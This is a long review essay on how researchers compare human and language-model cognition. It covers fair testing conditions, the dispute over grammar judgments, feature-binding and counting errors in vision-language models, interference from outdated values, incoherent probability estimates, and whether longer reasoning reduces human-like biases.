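A failure may have more to do with the test than with whoever took it, even when everyone agrees on the right answer. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a lesson from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Babies stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall.

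A better test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. This is much stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language than their failure to speak is.

Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same care, and gives three ways of making them fairer, mostly from research on image-recognition networks:

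- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it while people notice nothing, perhaps because their eyes can't detect the changes. One team put a simulated retina in front of several networks and altered a picture of a cat until the networks classified it as a dog. People who saw the altered picture briefly tended to call it a dog too.
- **Give people machine limits.** Networks confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to do the same, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
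- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks declined gradually, but on patches chosen for people. On patches chosen for networks, they showed the same sudden drop.

Only some differences between people and networks disappear under fairer conditions. Nine networks of the same general type could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but did little better than chance at telling whether the shapes were the same. Giving the networks human limits wouldn't help, since people find the task easy, and the networks already had the labels they needed, since there were only two possible answers. Firestone takes this failure as a sign of a deeper difference.

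In a nested sentence such as "The dogs that the boy near the gates feeds bark," the reader must match "feeds" to "boy" and "bark" to "dogs", and ignore "gates". In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at the hardest sentences of this type. Andrew Lampinen later found that the two groups had been tested under unequal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) explain in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had to complete the sentences without any explanation of the task.

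When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. A handful of examples seems too few to have taught the models the grammar, and the people had also learned from practice. Lampinen also looked again at the human data and found that people may have been no better than chance on the difficult sentences at the start of the experiment.

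### Extra demands that hide an ability

Psychologists use the term "task demands" for whatever makes a test hard apart from the ability it is supposed to measure. A child may understand a story, for example, but forget the question. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that such demands would hurt less capable models most, as they do younger children. They tested 13 openly available models without post-training, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

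Hu and Frank compared a more demanding and a less demanding way of testing the same ability. In one comparison, the model either had to write the answer to a reasoning problem or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. In one problem, a coat and a chair cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3, but the right one is $1.50. In the other comparison, they either asked the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, or directly compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences.

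Models generally did better on the less demanding tests. To see whether the gap depended on model size, Hu and Frank compared odds, because percentages leave little room for differences near 100%. In an invented example, a small model gets 60% right when choosing an answer and 30% when writing one, which gives odds of 1.5 and 0.43, a ratio of 3.5. A large model gets 90% and 80%, which gives odds of 9 and 4, a ratio of 2.25, so the extra demand lowers the small model's odds by a larger factor.

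As predicted, the gap was smaller for larger models in tests of number patterns, word prediction and grammar. For problems like the chair and coat, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The gap also shrank as a single model was trained, so a researcher who uses only the harder test may conclude that an ability appeared later than it did.

The chair and coat problems also show how an easier test can mislead. Larger models gave the tempting answer a much higher probability than the correct one. Small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave much more probability to other, unusual answers. A test that offers only two choices therefore makes the small models look better at avoiding a human error, even though they were more likely to give some other answer.

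### The dispute over grammar judgments

The choice of method mattered especially in a dispute over whether models know English grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical. They asked about each sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time on average, and guessing would have scored 50% because half the sentences were grammatical. The models answered "yes" 75% of the time and often changed their answers when asked again. Eighty people did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and were more consistent.

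Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that this test required models to know what "grammatically correct" means as well as to know grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the point of grammar being tested, and checked whether the GPT-3 models gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The models did so almost every time, except on deeply nested sentences, where people had scored only 47%.

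The original experiment required people to press one key for "correct" and another for "incorrect", but let the models answer freely. When the models were given the same instructions as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the people, and most of the models no longer favoured "yes". But the two GPT-3 models from the original study still performed near chance, so unequal instructions can't explain all of the models' failures.

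In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that judging a single sentence is different from choosing the better of two. When they tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by probability alone, the best cut-off classified only 58% to 60% correctly. They also found an answer that Hu and colleagues had wrongly marked correct. A model had written "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had counted the final C as its verdict that the sentence was correct.

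The cut-off is a poor test of grammar because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and choice of words. Researchers often express probability as surprisal, which is higher for less probable text and adds up word by word. Suppose a short sentence has a surprisal of 30 when grammatical and 38 when not, and a long one has 90 and 97. The model assigns lower surprisal to the grammatical version in both pairs, but no single cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly. Leivada and colleagues are right, though, that choosing correctly between two versions doesn't show that a model can reject an ungrammatical sentence presented alone.

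The two sides also disagreed about which answers should count as wrong. Dentella and colleagues attributed people's wrong answers to factors such as tiredness and distraction. Hu and colleagues thought many of them reflected differences in how people speak. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

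*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems. It describes a retest of questions from Dentella's group, which had reported that people understood simple statements better than models did. In one item, Cleo kisses Alice, and Mary kisses them both. The expected answer to whether anyone kissed Mary is no, but many readers might assume that Alice or Cleo kissed her back. New participants scored 85% when they could reread the statement and 73% when they couldn't, compared with the 90% reported earlier. People and some of the weaker models made more errors on questions about actions that are often returned, such as kissing.

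In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 outperformed people even when people could reread. They also had 350 people check the original researchers' marking of 840 longer model answers. Under their strict rule of 80% agreement, 191 answers originally marked wrong counted as right, and 54 marked right counted as wrong.

### Human-centred bias in both directions

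Millière and Rathkopf think researchers can misjudge models in two opposite ways. One is anthropomorphism, or crediting a model with a human ability without good evidence. The other is anthropocentrism, or using human standards to dismiss an ability the model has. They argue that efforts to avoid anthropomorphism have encouraged anthropocentrism, because researchers readily treat a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability but hesitate to treat success as proof that it has one.

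One form of anthropocentrism is to overlook other causes of failure. Besides task demands, Millière and Rathkopf mention that a model may fail because it does too little computation before answering, like a student who has to do a long calculation without paper. Interference inside the network can also cause errors. In arithmetic experiments, small networks learned a general method but still gave wrong answers because remnants of earlier memorisation interfered with it.

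Researchers can't always tell whether a task demand is separate from the ability under test. In one puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way, giving MNQ. Models did well with the normal alphabet but worse with a shuffled one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly. A researcher could check this by numbering the letters in the prompt. If the errors disappeared, difficulty with counting would be the likely cause.

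Millière and Rathkopf describe another form of anthropocentrism, mechanistic chauvinism, which is denying that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. For example, a model can be able to add even if its method is unfamiliar, as long as the method is general.

Researchers may also compare models with an idealised human. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that researchers who excuse people's slips should consider excusing a model's too, or else count both as errors. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, go further and question whether researchers should evaluate models with tests designed for people.

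Dentella and colleagues had already warned that if researchers can call any test unsuitable for models as soon as a model fails it, no result could disprove the claim that models have human-like abilities. This objection is serious, but researchers can meet it by testing their explanations for the failures. Hu and Frank predicted that extra demands would hurt small models most, and they could have been wrong. Lampinen's explanation would have failed if the examples hadn't helped.

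### Failures under ordinary prompts

Even if a model's internal probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, that is little use to someone who can see only its answers. Based on the percentages Dentella and colleagues report, the later of the two GPT-3 models accepted more than 80% of the ungrammatical sentences. A teacher who used it to check essays would have missed most of the mistakes. Hu and Frank couldn't use their method on commercial models that don't reveal their internal probabilities.

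The fairest test therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher testing whether a model represents grammar should remove every unrelated difficulty. *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a 2025 paper from Dentella's side of the dispute, defends asking models directly on the grounds that experimenters have long done the same with people. A company deciding whether to use a model has a simpler reason to ask it directly, because employees will use it that way.

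The order of options in an ordinary prompt can change a model's choice, even outside tests of psychological theory. When Huang and colleagues gave three models pairs of options to compare, between 30% and 66% of their choices depended on which option came first. A buyer who uses such a model to compare suppliers could get a different recommendation by swapping the order of two names. A supplier who lost the contract for this reason would be no better off if the model could have judged the bids properly under better conditions.

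Better prompts don't reliably solve the problem either. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found answers consistent with a known bias in 18% to 57% of cases, depending on the model and the bias. More detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 15% but increased one, overattribution, by up to 9%. A company that relies on detailed prompts to prevent bias would need to test the exact wording its employees use.

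## Errors caused by interference between items

Researchers learn more about how a system holds information by making a task harder in one way and tracking how errors increase than by measuring a single error rate. If a model misdescribes pictures more often when they contain more objects, it may simply be overloaded. If its errors also depend on how many colours and shapes the objects share, it is probably mixing the objects up.

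### Attaching features to the wrong object

Suppose a picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and a system registers both objects at once as four features: red, blue, square and circle. A red circle and a blue square would produce the same four. Unless the system also tracks which colour goes with which shape, it may report a red circle that isn't there. Psychologists call this mistake an illusory conjunction, and they call the difficulty of matching features to objects the binding problem.

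A system could avoid mixing up the features of different objects by using a separate unit for every combination of features. But ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 units instead of 20, and learning about red triangles would not help the system with red squares. People seem to reuse the same features for many objects. In 1980 Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed that people prevent mix-ups by attending to one object at a time. People who have to hurry do report illusory conjunctions, in which they combine features from different objects. Ku and colleagues point out that this interference should be worst when the objects have the most features in common, which researchers can test.

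Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, the models looked for a green circle among red circles, which they could identify by colour alone. They made no mistakes with up to 50 distractors. In the other task, called conjunction search, they looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so they had to combine colour and shape. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell well below that as the number grew. Because accuracy fell only in conjunction search, the results suggest that the errors came from difficulty binding colour to shape rather than from clutter.

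Conjunction search is also harder because the model has to tell an L from a T. A second experiment avoided this difficulty by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and mixing up their features can produce a yellow X. The models had to list every object in a picture, and they made more errors when the picture contained more triplets. The binding explanation would have failed if only the number of objects had mattered. The number of objects also had an effect, so binding may not be the only limit.

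Campbell and colleagues also split a picture into separate images with two objects each. GPT-4V, an earlier version of GPT-4 with vision, then listed all the features correctly in 100% of cases, up from 85%. The binding explanation predicts this improvement, but so does any theory in which too many objects overload the model. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) provides more direct evidence, tracing binding errors to faults in how models internally track objects by location.

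### Visual search in people and newer models

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same search pictures to 1,250 people and three small Google models. The error rates of people and models correlated at 0.82 across 18 kinds of display, where 1 would mean that the displays had the same order of difficulty for both. The similarity might come from a shared mechanism, or some pictures may be harder for any observer.

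One comparison separates these explanations better. The task was to find a yellow square among 127 other shapes. In one version, these were 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares, so someone who ignores everything blue still has 65 shapes to check, including the target. In another version, some of the 127 were blue circles, which left only 43 yellow shapes. People found this version easier, as expected if they filter by colour, but the models did worse on it.

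Binding errors, which mix up the features of different objects, could explain the models' result. For example, a model shown a yellow circle, a blue circle and a blue square could combine their features into a yellow square. In this version of the task, the models tended to report targets that weren't there. But in three-dimensional scenes where the distractors included textured yellow cubes, they missed up to 79% of real targets and almost never reported false ones. Mixed-up features should create false targets at least as readily as they hide real ones, so these models probably also fall back on a default answer when a picture is difficult.

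Stronger vision-language models do much better on conjunction search, such as finding a red T among red Ls and black Ts. In Wick's *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), GPT-4o was right 50% of the time with 32 letters, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes binding as a marked weakness of vision-language models, but the studies it cites date from 2025 or earlier.

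Accuracy this high can't reveal much about the method, so Wick also counted reasoning tokens. If a searcher checks letters one by one and stops at the target, a search with a target ends about halfway through on average, while a search without one has to cover every letter. Each extra letter should therefore cost about twice as much when there is no target. Wick compared the models with published reaction times for people:

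| Searcher and task | Cost per extra item, target present | Cost per extra item, target absent |
|---|---|---|
| People, conjunction search | 9.2 milliseconds | 25.7 milliseconds |
| GPT-5.5, red T among red Ls and black Ts | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| GPT-5.5, black T among black Ls | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

When the letters are coloured, GPT-5.5's pattern is the reverse of people's, which is evidence against it searching item by item and stopping at the target. When all the letters are black, its pattern runs in the same direction as people's. Wick emphasises the reversal in the conclusions, but the black-letter result suggests that GPT-5.5 searches differently depending on the display. It may also write more about a target it has found, which would lengthen its responses on successful searches without affecting the search itself.

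Claude Opus 4.8 used only about five tokens per picture, so we can learn little from its token counts. In another of Wick's tasks, it had to say whether any bar in a picture was tilted. When all the bars were vertical, it was right only 51 times out of 100. Problems with binding can't explain these errors, because the bars were all alike and the question concerned a single feature.

### Counting limits

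People can tell at a glance how many objects they are seeing, up to about four, an ability called subitizing. For larger numbers they have to count or estimate. Ku and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sunayana Rane and others, *Can generative multimodal models count to ten?*, as evidence of a similar limit in models. In Campbell and colleagues' experiments, models counted up to five objects accurately but did much worse with six or more.

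If interference causes this limit, similar objects should be harder to count, and they were. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. But illusory conjunctions can't explain the errors with identical objects, since swapping the colours of two red squares changes nothing. The models would have to be losing track of which locations they had already counted. They were also told to describe each object before giving a total, so they may instead have lost their place in a list that kept repeating "red square". Asking for the number alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

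Some counting failures don't look like the human limit. *Visual Enumeration Remains Challenging for Multimodal Generative AI* (2024) found that two older models made mistakes even with one or two objects, which suggests that they couldn't count at all. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (2025) tested 15 programs that draw pictures from written requests. Of these, 12 drew three apples correctly, 5 drew four, 1 drew six, 6 drew seven and none drew eight. A simple capacity limit doesn't predict the recovery at seven, but that recovery could be chance, since the results give only a pass or fail for each program and number.

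Someone who can only estimate large numbers should still draw more objects when asked for more. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) compared three image generators with a deliberately inaccurate simulated estimator. For requests between 12 and 30 objects, the number of objects the generators drew increased less consistently with the number requested than the simulated estimator's numbers did. The generators' problem therefore seems worse than rough estimation.

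Nobody has settled whether the newest vision-language models still have a counting limit. In Wick's test, GPT-5.5 counted correctly 99% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 97%, and Wick describes them as accurate where people would lose count. But the pictures contained at most four targets, a range in which older models also did well.

### Old values that intrude on new ones

Suppose a patient's record lists a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, and a doctor asks a model for the latest reading. If the model answers 128, it has given an older value instead of the current one. This error resembles what psychologists call proactive interference, in which older information disrupts a person's memory for newer information.

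Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models long lists that assigned up to 400 successive values to each of 46 categories, such as tools or landforms, then asked for the last value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, although under the heaviest loads the models increasingly invented values. Telling a model to forget the earlier values hardly helped, but adding a fake exchange that made the earlier part of the list look like a finished task helped much more.

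Wang and Sun concluded that models have something like a limited working memory, the small store in which people hold and update information. They contrasted the steady decline in models with earlier experiments on people, in which recall levels off as old values accumulate. But a steady decline doesn't require a limited store. Suppose a model keeps every value and chooses among them at random, with the current value eight times as likely to be chosen as any single old one. With k old values, the chance of a correct answer is 8 ÷ (8 + k):

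| Old values | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the current value | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Each doubling lowers accuracy by 13 to 17 points, which would look almost like a straight line on Wang and Sun's graphs, even though this imaginary model has forgotten nothing. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the errors come from a full store or from competition among stored values.

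The length of the list could also cause errors. Wang and Sun controlled for this by keeping the list the same and asking about fewer categories, but that reduced how much the model had to answer without changing how many old values competed with each current one. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a better control, replacing the old values with unrelated lines to keep the prompt the same length. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect with the unrelated lines but made many mistakes with the old values. Equal accuracy would have refuted the interference explanation. Of the model's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. Measurements inside open models also showed that the current value was usually still readable when the model gave an old one. This is expected if the values compete, but not if the model has run out of room to store the current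 one.

If interference comes from a single limited memory, models that resist one kind should also resist others. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested this by giving 39 models the same lists and asking for either the first or the latest value in each category. The two scores correlated at only 0.21, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true correlation could be moderate. The reasoning model o1 ranked first at recalling first values and 35th at recalling the latest. All 39 models recalled first values better than latest ones, whereas people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older information.

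Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the models attend too much to the beginning of a text. If so, intruding values should come from early in the list, and they did when there were few updates. But Guo and colleagues found that the most recent of the outdated values intruded more often than chance, and Wang and Sun found the same at low loads. These findings may not conflict, because the experiments differed in how many variables the models had to track and how the lists were arranged. However, a general bias toward early text can't explain both.

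Newer models handle simple updates well. In Guo and colleagues' test with 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. The team then wrote warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations that moved items between slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the current contents of a slot in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 of 40. Nine of Opus's failures occurred because it ran out of space for its answer. Both models were right every time when they saw only the final state. These results matter to anyone who relies on a model to follow a long log, but they are weak evidence of interference, because a single slip in working out thousands of dependent moves would also produce a wrong answer.

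### Probabilities that don't add up

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) studied patterns of error in how models judge probability. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of future weather and political events, then combined the answers in sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). This sum has one more positive term than negative terms. In people and in all four models, sums with a larger surplus of positive terms tended to be further above zero.

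Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In this theory, people estimate a probability by bringing some examples to mind and counting how many fit. Because a few examples are weak evidence, they then move the estimate towards the middle, as if they had also seen some imaginary examples on each side. If x of N examples fit and there are β imaginary examples on each side, the estimate is

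(x + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

With eight real examples and one imaginary example each for and against an event, someone who thinks the event has probability p will answer 0.8p + 0.1 on average. Suppose the correct sum is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0. The average answers will give 0.5 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.1. Each positive term adds 0.1 and each negative term subtracts 0.1, so a sum whose correct value is zero should come to 0.2 if it has two more positive terms than negative ones.

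The theory also explains why repeated answers vary most for events that are about as likely as not. The number of fitting examples varies most for these events, so a graph of variance against the average answer forms an upside-down U. As the theory predicts, sums with a surplus of two were further from zero than sums with a surplus of one, and answers varied less for nearly certain events. The absence of either difference would have counted against the theory.

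But other theories fit the same results. In 2014, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people leave their estimates unadjusted but sometimes misread an example. If they misread one in ten, the average answer is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which also equals 0.8p + 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their results don't distinguish between the two theories. They prefer the sampler because next-word prediction can be described as a form of Bayesian inference, though this argument assumes something about word order that they admit may not strictly hold.

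Asking repeatedly about an impossible event could distinguish the two explanations. The sampler never finds a fitting example, so with the numbers above its answer is always exactly 0.1. Someone who misreads examples would give varying answers. Zhu and Griffiths repeated each question only five times, too few to measure this difference well.

A model's answers might also cluster around middling numbers for reasons unrelated to sampling, perhaps because those numbers are common in its training text. Zhu and Griffiths point out that even someone who answers 0.5 to every question produces sums that are further above zero when the surplus is larger. Those answers would never vary, but answers with a weaker tendency toward the middle could.

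The strongest 2026 models are much more coherent on a related test. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for probabilities both directly and in pieces. For example, a model might estimate how likely a claim is to be true, how likely its source is to be careful, how likely the claim would be if the source were careful, and how likely it would be if the source were careless. Combining the last three estimates should give the first. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the combined ones by 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. Smaller models were less consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers tended to be higher than the combined ones and Gemini 3.8 Flash's lower, but most of the inconsistency varied from question to question.

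Haiku and Gemini show opposite tendencies, so a single bias common to all language models is unlikely. These tendencies don't refute the sampler, though, because it also predicts errors in both directions. Suppose a source has an 80% chance of being careful, and a claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 20% if not. With the same sampler as before, the direct answer would average 71% and the combined one 67%. Swapping the 90% and 20% would change these averages to 37% and 41%, reversing the direction of the error. Potash reports that errors varied between questions but not whether they changed direction in this way.

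Potash's questions also gave models evidence they could calculate from. When the questions stated every probability, all seven models were nearly consistent on the simpler ones, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were inconsistent on some of the harder ones. Zhu and Griffiths asked models to guess about the future, which gave them nothing to calculate from. The newest models may still answer such questions incoherently.

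## Whether longer reasoning reduces human-like errors

Developers often compare a model that writes reasoning tokens with a person who stops to think. If the comparison holds, a model should make fewer human-like errors when it writes more reasoning before answering. Researchers have tested this by blocking the reasoning, lengthening it, and giving models tasks that people are known to do worse on when they think carefully.

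### Dual-process theory

The comparison comes from dual-process theory, which holds that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic (often called System 1) and the other slow and deliberate (System 2). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces the modern theory to work from the 1970s onward, including an early version by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans. In most versions of the theory, biases come mainly from fast thinking, and people can avoid them by slowing down.

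The standard example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. The problem is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each has a tempting wrong answer that a quick check would expose.

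Psychologists still argue about dual-process theory. Wim De Neys has proposed that people often sense that the tempting answer is wrong before they deliberate. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats intuition and deliberation as shorter and longer runs of one process. So if a model doesn't behave as the theory predicts, models may differ from people, or the theory may be wrong about people too.

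### Reflection tests on early GPT models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test to ten OpenAI models and 455 people. They wrote new versions because the originals were probably in the models' training data. In an example from the preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, so the camera costs 20 cents, not 40.

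The smallest models gave the tempting answer less than 5% of the time, because they mostly gave other wrong answers or nonsense. The rate rose to 21% in a mid-sized GPT-3 and to between 70% and 90% in the largest versions. A model apparently has to understand such a question fairly well before it makes the human mistake. With ChatGPT the pattern reversed:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
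| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

ChatGPT also wrote out its working in most of its answers, which GPT-3 had not done. To test whether this explained the improvement, the team told ChatGPT to give the shortest possible answer, with no explanation. The models stopped writing out their working, but GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and it now gave the tempting answer 10% of the time. Written reasoning helped GPT-4 a little, but most of the improvement over GPT-3 didn't depend on it.

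Adding reasoning had a larger effect on the older model, GPT-3. When the team told it to use algebra, its share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its share of correct answers rose only to 28%. Most of its new reasoning was faulty, so it often replaced the human-like error with a different one. Counting only human-like errors would therefore have overestimated the benefit.

Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had developed better intuitions. They showed how this could happen by giving GPT-3 solved examples before each problem. On problems like the bat and ball, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples, with no written reasoning. Subtracting the known difference from the total and halving the result solves all of these problems. ChatGPT may have learned this rule in training, in which case its success on them would not be evidence of careful thought.

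One rule can't explain all of ChatGPT's progress, though. The team also asked 50 questions containing a false assumption, similar to "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" (It was Noah.) GPT-3 identified the false assumption 18% of the time, GPT-3.5 74% and GPT-4 88%. The questions had little else in common, so a single rule would not have helped.

### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

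Deliberation sometimes harms people's performance, so if models err as people do, it should sometimes harm theirs too. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) took six tasks from psychology on which deliberation hurts people and compared models' direct answers with their answers after written reasoning. They expected reasoning to hurt models only on tasks where the cause of the harm in people would also apply to models. It clearly hurt models on three of the six.

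In one task, the model is given strings of letters produced by hidden rules and has to judge whether new strings follow them. People do this better when they don't try to put the rules into words. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when it answered directly and about 63% when it reasoned first. The paper's headline drop is larger, at 36.3 percentage points, but it compares the reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o, so other differences between the two models could explain some of the gap.

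In another task, the model saw a picture of a face and had to find a second picture of the same person among five faces. People who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it, because words capture single features better than how those features fit together. All six models were less accurate when they reasoned before answering, five of them by more than chance would explain. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 98% to 95%.

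The remaining task in which reasoning hurt performance produced the most informative errors. Models had to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after every guess, repeating the list until they got all ten right. One feature of the vehicles matched the correct group 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could look up the earlier feedback for that colour. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score someone would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. A general loss of accuracy would not predict this plateau. People who try to explain their choices also fall back on such rules.

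On the other three tasks, reasoning had no consistent harmful effect:

- **Choosing an apartment.** People had to remember 48 facts, each shown for one second, and chose worse when they deliberated. Models had all the facts in the prompt and could add up the advantages. Reasoning usually helped, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices.
- **Tilting cups.** People judge better when water will reach the rim if they imagine tilting the cup than if they reason in words. The models had no experience of handling cups to draw on. They scored between 35% and 42% without reasoning, and reasoning made no reliable difference.
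- **Spotting contradictions.** People get worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first explain how both could be true. Most models were close to guessing without reasoning, so they had little accuracy to lose. On one set of sentences GPT-4o rose from 53% to 94%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had started highest, fell from 73% to 68%.

The explanation for the last of these is the weakest, because nobody could have known that models would do badly without reasoning before running the test. Liu and colleagues also admit that they had to change the tasks to suit models, which may have removed the harm.

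The analogy between people and models worked well for finding failures. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers, and found that reasoning hurt performance significantly more often in theirs, and by larger amounts. But this was an easy standard to beat, because the earlier results came from general benchmarks that weren't chosen to make reasoning fail. Liu and colleagues don't claim that people and models work the same way.

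### Reasoning length and human response times

If reasoning tokens resemble human effort, models should use more of them on problems that take people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 study by de Varda and others that found this in DeepSeek-R1. Within a task, the length of the model's reasoning correlated with people's response times at 0.57 on average. Across seven tasks, the correlation between average reasoning length and average response time was 0.97.

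Critics replied that a model can write at length about 2 + 2, and that the same problems can be hard for two systems for different reasons. Hu and Wang looked for a more specific resemblance between people and models. People were reliably slower on sums that involve carrying when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern in the number of tokens it used. This is better evidence of a resemblance than an overall correlation, though any system that writes out a sum also has to write an extra step for carrying.

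The match doesn't extend to every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found it in abductive reasoning (inferring the most likely explanation), even after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match when people and models responded to invented words, possibly because reading an invented word doesn't involve steps that a model could write down.

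### A test of six biases with more and less reasoning

Obada Kraishan ran the most direct test of whether reasoning reduces bias, in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026). The test used 30 of Malberg and colleagues' prompt pairs, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains), escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing plan because of what one has already invested), availability, and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for one's existing beliefs).

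Kraishan tested seven models from four families, comparing reasoning models with versions that did not reason. The reasoning limits were 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The reasoning model was not less biased than its partner in any family. On average, its bias score was 0.031 larger in size (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time (p = .157), so this is not good evidence that reasoning makes bias worse. A substantial improvement on these prompts is also unlikely, because the lower end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010, and typical scores are 0.24 to 0.30.

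The bias also did not reliably shrink as any of the models wrote more. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction, and it was as strong at the highest amounts of reasoning as with no reasoning. Four of the other biases ran in the opposite direction in all seven models, though with five prompts per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. The availability bias was close to zero.

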